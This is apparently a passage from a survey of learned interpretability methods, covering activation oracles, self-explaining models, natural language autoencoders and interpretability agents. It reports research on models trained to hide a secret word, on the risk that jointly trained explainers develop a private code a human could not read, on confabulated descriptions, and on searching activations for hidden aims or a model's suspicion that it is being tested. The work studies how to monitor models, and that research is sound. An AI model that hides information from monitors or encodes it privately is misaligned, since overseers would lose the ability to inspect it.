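The oracles were not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that they often answer wrongly instead of admitting uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes two common faults. An oracle may hallucinate specific details, or it may answer so vaguely that no evidence could count against it. Some correct answers are also less impressive than they look, because the oracle has only reconstructed the surrounding text and answered from that, as a person reading the text could have done.

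Bauer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the questions about chatbot instructions, whose answers they think are often hard to recover from the activations. If the person who wrote the data knows the right answer but the activation doesn't contain it, training rewards the oracle for guessing or for giving a general answer that is rarely wrong.

They therefore made new questions from the target's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Another language model split this text in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. The right answer came from what the target wrote next. This ties the answer more closely to the target's own processing, though the model that wrote the question could only guess what the activations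 contained.

Replacing the old questions with the new ones raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310 on the researchers' own tests, where 0 is chance. Adding several other changes, such as giving the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435. The new questions at first made hallucination look worse, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the answers becoming specific enough to be wrong. Later changes raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers describe the improved oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use, but say they still hallucinate frequently.

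A user can filter out many wrong answers by asking the same question repeatedly. On the Taboo game, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left only 19.4% of the cases, but the oracle was right in 94.3% of them. The method helps against random guesses but would not catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

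Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found an error of that sort. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, and then trained oracles on the activations of these versions. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf" than oracles trained on other models. When the model under test gave hints and had been trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on the model under test.

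A simple linear classifier could still find the secret word in the oracle's activations, even when the oracle did not name it. Bersia and Gaintseva also tracked which words ranked highest in the oracle's layers, and found that other words outranked the secret word in the later layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. One possible reason is that the secret word is present in every training example but is hardly ever the right answer, so an oracle can do well in training by ignoring it.

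The experiment used one small model, one game and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. But it suggests that training an oracle on a model that may be hiding something, which is the natural way to inspect it, may teach the oracle to leave out exactly what the model hides. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by training on an earlier version without the hidden trait, which is possible only if such a version exists and people know which one it is.

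### Models trained to explain themselves

An explainer made from a copy of the target might have an advantage over any other explainer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call this advantage privileged access and test for it with the following types of question. The explainer was always a separately trained copy, so strictly speaking it described the model it had been before this training.

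- **What does this direction in the activation space respond to?** The training answers were labels that language models had written for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries. The researchers took them from Neuronpedia, a public collection.
- **What happens if someone changes this activation?** The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some of its activations replaced by those for "Rome is the capital of". The researchers made the replacement and recorded whether the answer changed and to what.
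- **What happens if someone removes this part of the input?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers ran it again without the hint and recorded the answer.

The labels for dictionary entries are only as accurate as the method that produced them. The answers about replaced activations and removed hints are exact because they record what the target did, and a program can generate any number of them.

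Without training, Qwen3-8B was very bad at predicting its own behaviour. It gave an exactly correct account of a replaced activation 5% of the time and of a removed hint 9% of the time. After training, it reached 64% and 83%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size from another developer, reached 54% and 58% with the same training to explain Qwen3-8B. For dictionary entries, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and compared more explainers, one of them much larger:

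| Explainer | Agreement with the labels (0–100) | Predicting when whole activations occur (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chatbot version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known entry | 58.5 | 38.9 |
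| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The right-hand column shows the harder test, because the explainers had trained only on dictionary entries but had to describe whole activations. The target did much better on this test than a related model with nearly nine times as many weights. It also needed less data to learn. With 0.8% of the training entries, it reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its own final score, which was lower.

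These results support a narrower claim than privileged access suggests. The target's predecessor explained the target just as well as the target explained itself, so similarity of activations seems to be what matters, as Li and colleagues also conclude. Llama-3.1-70B needs a converter because its activations have a different length from the target's. When the converter was not trained beforehand, the larger model's score on whole activations fell from 33.8 to 12.6, so much of its handicap came from converting the activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that trains its converter more thoroughly, first to rebuild the text from the activations and then to answer questions. With this system, Qwen3-4B answered questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 0.274 against 0.286 for overlap with the wording of the right answers.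 However, those questions were about the content of the text, and nobody has shown that a better converter would also close the gap for questions about interventions.

The large gap for removed hints may have a simpler explanation. The explainer receives only the question and the hint, with no activations. A copy of Qwen3-8B has learned the same facts and makes the same mistakes, so it could predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. It could score well this way without any information about how it arrives at answers.

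Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started from the problem that nobody has a supply of explanations known to be faithful. They made substitutes by measuring how much each word affects the model's prediction:

influence of a word = p(prediction | whole text) − p(prediction | text without the word)

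If a model is 90% sure that "I hate waking up early" is negative, but only 40% sure once "hate" is blotted out, the influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.5. The word with the most influence became the training answer to the question of which word mattered most. To test an explanation, Doi and colleagues blotted out the word the model named and checked whether the model's prediction changed.

On one collection of texts labelled by sentiment, the words that a 7-billion-weight model named as decisive changed its prediction 12% of the time before training and 30% after. The substitute answers did so only 34% of the time, since often no single word determines the prediction. Training on one form of explanation also helped with others. A model that had learned to name the decisive word became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own prediction. On news topics, however, the same model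 got worse at naming the word.

A trained explainer can occasionally do better than its training answers. Li and colleagues looked at 100 descriptions that received the lowest possible score for agreement with the labels. More than 40 of these failures were due to poor labels, and about 27 were clear errors by the explainer. In one case, the dictionary entry was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label was about computational terms, but the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. An explainer trained on thousands of labels can average out their random mistakes, but it can't correct for a mistake that runs through all of them.

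### Questions without known answers

The people who most need an explainer want to know, for example, whether a model has a hidden aim, or what an apparently reliable network actually relies on. For an ordinary model, nobody can write the training answers to such questions. A program can compute a neuron's activations or the effect of removing a hint, but it cannot compute in the same way whether a model is deceiving its users. Hankins's dilemma therefore still applies in a weaker form. The builders of a learned explainer do not need to understand the target, but they do need answers to some questions about it, and they have to hope that the explainer's skill extends to the rest.

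Model organisms supply some of the missing answers, because their makers know what they hid. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs differ from the original model in only one or a few narrow ways, whereas training a commercial model changes many things at once. A word that a model has learned not to say is also much simpler than a hidden plan. Success on such models is some evidence that an oracle would find a real hidden aim, but it does not give a good estimate of how often.

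The blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found are the most worrying evidence. Their oracles failed to name the secret word of the model being inspected but often still named those of other models. A test on known secrets could therefore have suggested that the oracles worked. Li and colleagues advise checking a model's trained self-descriptions against experiments on the model whenever much depends on them. Bauer and colleagues are more hopeful about a form of training that needs no labels, in which a second model has to rebuild the activation from its description.

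## Explainers trained to rebuild what they describe

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to train an explainer without known correct explanations. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A program can measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, so nobody has to know what the activation means. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

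An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into a narrower form and then reconstruct it. A sparse autoencoder compresses the input into a few entries from a dictionary, while a natural language autoencoder compresses it into a few short paragraphs of English. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method as the natural language autoencoder and tried it on Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of that work while writing their own paper and credit it there.

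### From an activation to words and back

The researchers run a text through the target and save its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. They rescale this activation, h, to length 1. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h in the place of one of the words. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, another copy of the target, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without h or the original text, and outputs its own estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training reduces this loss:

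loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both activations have length 1, so the squared distance between them is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for one at right angles to the original and 4 for one in the opposite direction (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it turns another into (1, 0), the result is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, so the first description is much better by this measure.

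Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.1), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), their squared distances from the originals are 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24. The FVE is 1 − 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.52.

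### Training the two models

At each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the researchers update the two models separately. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation from the description. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Its reward is the negative of the squared distance. For the openly available models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. In the example, the two descriptions of (0.6, 0.8) have rewards of −0.08 and −0.80. The average is −0.44, so the first description becomes more likely and the second less likely. The reconstructor stays fixed during this update and only scores the descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting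 behaviour helps keep the text readable.

Starting both models as plain copies of the target did not work, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, saved the target's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each shortened text by giving the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

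Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the texts, not the activations, so the verbalizer began by imitating another model's guesses about what the target was attending to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this "inevitably introduces unknown biases". After the rest of the training, the verbalizer still wrote in the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings. The method therefore needs a supply of reasonable guesses, though it doesn't need known answers.

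The descriptions became more informative with training, although the loss did not reward this. The researchers tested them in five settings where they expected an activation to contain certain information. Scores rose in all five for three Claude models, sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model that could read the whole text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions improved but don't show that they were needed to get the information. The writing got worse during training, which is unsurprising because nothing rewarded good writing. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring usefulness, false claims and writing quality as well as reconstruction.

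### Private codes and copied text

The loss does not require a description to mean what it appears to mean. Two models trained together could develop a private code in which, for example, a sentence about violins stands for a legal text. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a human reader would not know that the description referred to a legal text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose.

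Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by rewording the descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing should break a code that depends on particular words but preserve ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers expected this because both changes remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the drop after removing contradictions suggests that some false claims were helping the reconstructor.

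*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft from October, reports a similar test on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A model that was not part of the autoencoder reworded the descriptions of 60 activations. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle between the original reconstruction and one made from a different activation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2% of that angle. But 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than a quarter of the angle, and a person could not have told which ones by reading them.

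Together, these tests are fairly good evidence that the autoencoders studied so far do not depend on a private code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce one.

A verbalizer can also get a good reconstruction by copying the target's original text. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers, so given that text, it would produce nearly the same activation. Chalnev argues that this puts strong pressure on the verbalizer to guess the text instead of describing the activation. A copied text would be accurate, but the reader already has it. The Claude verbalizers sometimes quoted sentences word for word, but they could not have copied everything, because the training texts were longer than the descriptions.

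A description does have room for a summary of the input, however. Denamganaï cites a study by Anurin, which found that the openly released autoencoders largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could even use descriptions written for another model, though reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to about 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This is further evidence against a private code, but it also suggests that much of the descriptions' content is not specific to the target model. Chalnev likewise found that descriptions contained mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For example, when a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles.

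### Conclusions that the activation does not contain

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may do some reasoning of its own. Chalnev gives the example of someone who wants to know which intermediate results the target has reached halfway through a calculation. If the verbalizer can infer the problem from the activation, it might solve the problem itself and report an answer that the target had not yet computed.

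Chalnev tested this with short multiplications such as 4 × 7, using the activation just before the answer. The verbalizer got 46% of the one-digit answers right and none of the longer ones. It mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem was. Yet a linear classifier could read the first digit of the two-digit answers from the same activations every time. In this test the verbalizer failed to report information that was in the activation, rather than reasoning too much. A verbalizer that was better at arithmetic could still do the multiplication itself.

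Linear classifiers also did better than the verbalizer's descriptions on six simple yes-or-no questions. They correctly identified whether a film review was positive 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for another model that answered from the descriptions. A classifier is therefore the better choice when the question is known in advance, at least if it is simple, while a verbalizer is more useful when nobody knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question can itself suggest an answer. An activation oracle asked whether the target believes the user is Russian may simply guess yes, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint.

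*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), which Denamganaï also cites, found that the output of such explainers often reflects their own knowledge instead of the target's. This is especially hard to notice when the explainer starts as a copy of the target.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is "fundamentally a black box", and so concede Hankins's premise that a learned explainer is itself opaque. They cannot determine which part of an activation led to a given statement, and they think the verbalizer could describe structure that is not there. They think sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers are less prone to this because these methods apply only simple operations to the activation. The descriptions also cover only what an activation contains at one point in the computation. They do not show the procedure the target follows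 or how it combines information across layers, which is much of what its builders want to know.

### False claims in the descriptions

A confabulation is a fluent but false claim in an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man grabs a carrot. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme it went on to use, but also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt.

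The researchers measured how often this happens with claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge the claims, and it made occasional mistakes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. One description of a text on Korean history correctly identified records of the Joseon dynasty but named a source that the text did not mention.

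The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction improved a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not itself cause the confabulations. The flat rate also means that a rising FVE is not evidence that individual claims are becoming more accurate.

To test whether the reconstructor could expose false claims, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual texts were too noisy for a reader to judge reliably which claims to believe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses "grounding" for how much removing a claim worsens the reconstruction, and distinguishes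 it from truth. A false claim can be grounded. If a description names the wrong king from the right dynasty, for example, the name may still help the reconstructor, in which case training rewards the verbalizer for keeping it.

Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing in several of these descriptions were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by other methods. They have searched descriptions this way for hidden aims and for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. But they cannot check claims about what a model plans or suspects against the input text, and nobody knows whether such claims are false as often as claims about the text itself.

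Zhang and Turner tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary summaries and the other on statements they had asked Claude to write that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model judged the claims in the finished descriptions.

| Warm start | FVE after the warm start | Final FVE | Accurate claims at the end |
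|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. After the warm start, 21% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were accurate, and reinforcement learning lowered that rate. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate stayed flat. The results may differ because Zhang and Turner used a much smaller model and less data.

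A possible explanation is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. The last paragraph of a description usually covers the final token, and even the deliberately false summaries tended to quote that token correctly. Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraphs, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

Another run added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the descriptions within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it only took up space that could go to other words. Training therefore removes useless text, but a false statement that varies with the activation can be useful for rebuilding it.

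### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

An intervention also used the carrot couplet. The prompt ended with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Earlier work had found such planning in Claude Haiku 3.5.

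Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original version's from the edited one's to get a direction, Δ. They then added this direction to the target's activation at the end of the first line:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

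The number α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h, so α = 0.5 moves the activation by half its length. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The researchers report that the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description should be a more precise test, but it had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain the failures, but the plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

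Adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had been planning. The researchers therefore ran another experiment where the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is better evidence because the edit did not contain the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

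An intervention of this kind is evidence only for the words that someone changes. The description of the couplet also contained invented lines of verse, and the steering still worked. The intervention is also stronger evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer, because the reconstructor might have produced a similar direction from two descriptions written by a person.

### Recognising an activation and describing it correctly

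*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right activation from among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but took this mostly as confirmation that the training had worked, rather than as evidence that the descriptions were good.

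Denamganaï tested the two abilities separately, using 40 conversations. He fed each candidate description to the reconstructor and compared the result with the target's real activation:

score = cos(ĥ, h)

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. One test compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. It scored higher in all 320 comparisons. The other test compared it with copies in which another model had made one claim false. For example, one description said that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered copy said copyright. The original scored higher only 60.2% of the time (with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations), where guessing would give 50%.

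The reconstructor seems to respond mainly to how much of the wording changes. Its reconstructions were already about 22 degrees from the real activations. Making one claim false increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Denamganaï had predicted something like this from the loss, which compares each reconstruction with one activation but never compares a true description with a false one.

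This is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the reconstructor may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, or it may be fairly useful for doing so. Denamganaï tested one autoencoder for one small model, with a single random seed. He made the false claims by editing, so they may differ from the confabulations a verbalizer produces on its own. All of them were about the conversation, not what the target was planning.

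He also had to assume that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true. If the other model changed a claim that was already false, both descriptions were wrong. This may have happened often, since Zhang and Turner found that fewer than one in ten claims from their own autoencoder for a closely related model were accurate. Such cases would pull the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor could recognise true claims. But the test also favoured the autoencoder, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and its score used the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

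The scoring method may have hidden some of the reconstructor's ability. Using a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output, Denamganaï separated original descriptions from superficially altered ones with a score of 0.903, where 0.5 is chance. The cosine scored 0.533 on the same task. He has not yet tried the classifier on the descriptions with one false claim.

Denamganaï recommends that researchers test autoencoders against false descriptions that are as specific as the true ones. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog, had already asked for evaluations that are hard to game. Denamganaï also suggests adding a term to the loss that compares true descriptions with false ones. A standard form is:

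penalty = max(0, γ − score of the true description + highest score of a false one)

γ is the margin by which the true description should outscore the best false one. If γ is 0.1, the true description scores 0.93, and the best false one scores 0.92, then the penalty is 0.1 − 0.93 + 0.92 = 0.09. The penalty is zero when the true description leads by at least 0.1. Denamganaï has not trained an autoencoder this way, though he thinks the released autoencoders would be a suitable starting point.

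This training would require descriptions that someone knows to be true or false. People can check claims about a conversation against the transcript. For claims about a model's plans or aims, Denamganaï proposes deliberately causing the internal state, for instance by steering the target or training a model organism, and then confirming its presence by separate means. Researchers would again need known answers, which the natural language autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

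## Explainers that run experiments on the network

A language model can also investigate the target network by proposing a hypothesis about some part of it, choosing an experiment, reading the result and revising the hypothesis. Researchers use the term "agent" for a language model that works in several steps using tools.

This design changes Hankins's dilemma. The agent is as opaque as any other learned explainer, but its tools are ordinary hand-written programs, and a log can record every experiment and its result. Someone who distrusts the agent can run the same experiment on the same target and check whether the results match. An activation oracle provides only an answer. GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons were based on recorded evidence, but a fixed procedure selected that evidence, so GPT-4 could not gather more when an explanation was doubtful.

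### A forerunner for image networks

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system that describes neurons in image networks. MAIA is built on a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It writes short programs that find the photographs on which a neuron is most active, generate new pictures or edit existing ones. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate a picture of a pet wearing one and another of a child wearing one, and compare the neuron's activity.

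To test MAIA against known answers, the researchers built 85 artificial neurons from a program that detects named concepts. People who saw the right answer preferred MAIA's description to that of an earlier single-pass system 73% of the time. On the quarter of the neurons that human experts had also described, they preferred MAIA's description to the expert's 53% of the time. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA still needs human supervision, because it tends to seek confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few pictures. The image generator also sometimes fails to produce the image MAIA requests, which spoils the experiment.

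Later researchers have kept much of MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent with modified versions of MAIA's tools and a newer language model. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and limits it to 25 rounds.

### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent to explain circuits in language models, then examined whether its apparent success meant anything. A circuit is the set of components that together carry out a particular task. Most of the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The other components were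 blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token separately. Human researchers had already found which components belonged to each circuit, so the agent only had to work out what each one did.

The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had three main tools:

- The logit lens takes a component's output and applies the network's last step to it, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. This shows which words the component favours.
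- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, and measures how the network's prediction changes.
- Attention patterns list the weight that a head gives to each token.

A fourth function numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can point to the right one.

For each component, the agent received 20 prompts from the task, with logit lens and attention results for ten of them. In every round it analysed the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and requested experiments, stating the purpose of each. A separate program ran the experiments and returned the results. The agent's instructions required patching, since the other two tools only observe the network. It stopped when it had a final hypothesis.

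In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the first results, the head placed most of its attention weight at the word "to" on the person who was not giving anything. The agent's hypotheses included that the head picks out recipients, that it picks out whoever is not acting, and that it simply attends to a certain position in the sentence. The agent then tried sentences with other verbs, such as "Sarah talked to", changed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who has not acted, but does not do this for companies. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16.

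This is close to the published account, in which the head copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. But the agent added that the specialization "makes evolutionary sense". It had not tested that claim, although it was instructed to rely only on experimental results. A reader of the log can see which claims are based on experiments and discard the rest.

### Scoring the agent against published findings

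Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits that human researchers had explained in earlier papers.

| Task | Right continuation | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…John gave a drink to" | Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| The same | Mary | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | O | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
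| Which colour was the pencil? | blue | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Which object is in Box F? | apple | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

The earlier papers had sorted each circuit's components into groups with a shared function. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the agent's description of each component to the published group description that fitted it best, and the score was the share of components it put in the right group. Claude also sorted the components into groups itself, and the researchers compared its groups with the published ones. For example, if the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E} and Claude's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}, only C is in the wrong place under the best pairing of groups, and the score is 4 out of 5.

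Over all its runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, and it averaged 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component analysis. It did fairly well on most tasks, though it rarely matched the published accounts completely. For comparison, the researchers ran the tools on ten prompts, with patching prompts drawn at random, and gave Claude all the results at once. This single-pass version did about as well as the agent.

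By this measure, letting the agent choose its experiments brought no improvement. Haklay and colleagues partly blame the measure, which scores only the final description, not whether the agent tested it on new kinds of sentence. This is plausible, because the judge only had to pick the nearest of two to seven descriptions, and finding out that a head ignores companies would hardly ever change that choice.

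There is some evidence that experiments help. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested a similar agent, HYVE, on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. When they removed the stage in which HYVE tests its hypotheses, the share of tasks it identified correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4.

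### Why agreement can mislead

Research agents are often scored on whether they replicate published findings, but those findings may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from a large general collection, and it gave the previous token the most weight in only 42% of them. The label might still be right for the original task, which used different texts, but an agent that reported the inconsistency would have lost marks.

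The box task gave a similar result. In published work, human researchers had described 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as fetching the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples and found that the heads behave quite differently from one another. One head attended most to the right object in 90% of cases, another in 2%. For a third head, the logit lens showed a wrong object from the prompt as the most likely next word in 66% of cases.

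The papers may also have been in the agent's training data. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the Mary and John task, without letting it run anything, it listed the heads by number and described what they do, including all three that copy the recipient's name. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. This memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude's analyses never mentioned recognising the task, usually used different terms from the paper, and still contained mistakes.

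To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before returning them:

returned result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

If a head's true attention weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the shuffled ones are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and α is 0.8, the agent receives (0.24, 0.66, 0.10), which points to the wrong token. An agent that only recited the paper would be unaffected. Both the agent and the single-pass version got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so memory cannot account for all of their success. Below that level they hardly got worse, either because they remembered the answer or because the true pattern was still visible through the noise. A model might also partly remember a paper and abandon the remembered answer only when the evidence plainly contradicts it, so the test does not rule out that memory helped.

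An agent can also guess the algorithm when a task has few sensible solutions. Claude said that it did not know the circuit for the box task, but from a single example it described an algorithm much like the published one. Khan and colleagues reduced these risks by using artificial circuits that no well-known paper explains, though such circuits are smaller and tidier than those in ordinary networks.

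### Exchanging components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads really do the same job, giving one the other's weights should hardly change what the network predicts. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. The researchers exchange each set separately, on 40 examples per task, and measure how far the probabilities for the next token move:

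distance between two heads = ½ (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical. JSD₁ is the value for exchanging the first set of weights, and JSD₂ is the value for exchanging the second.

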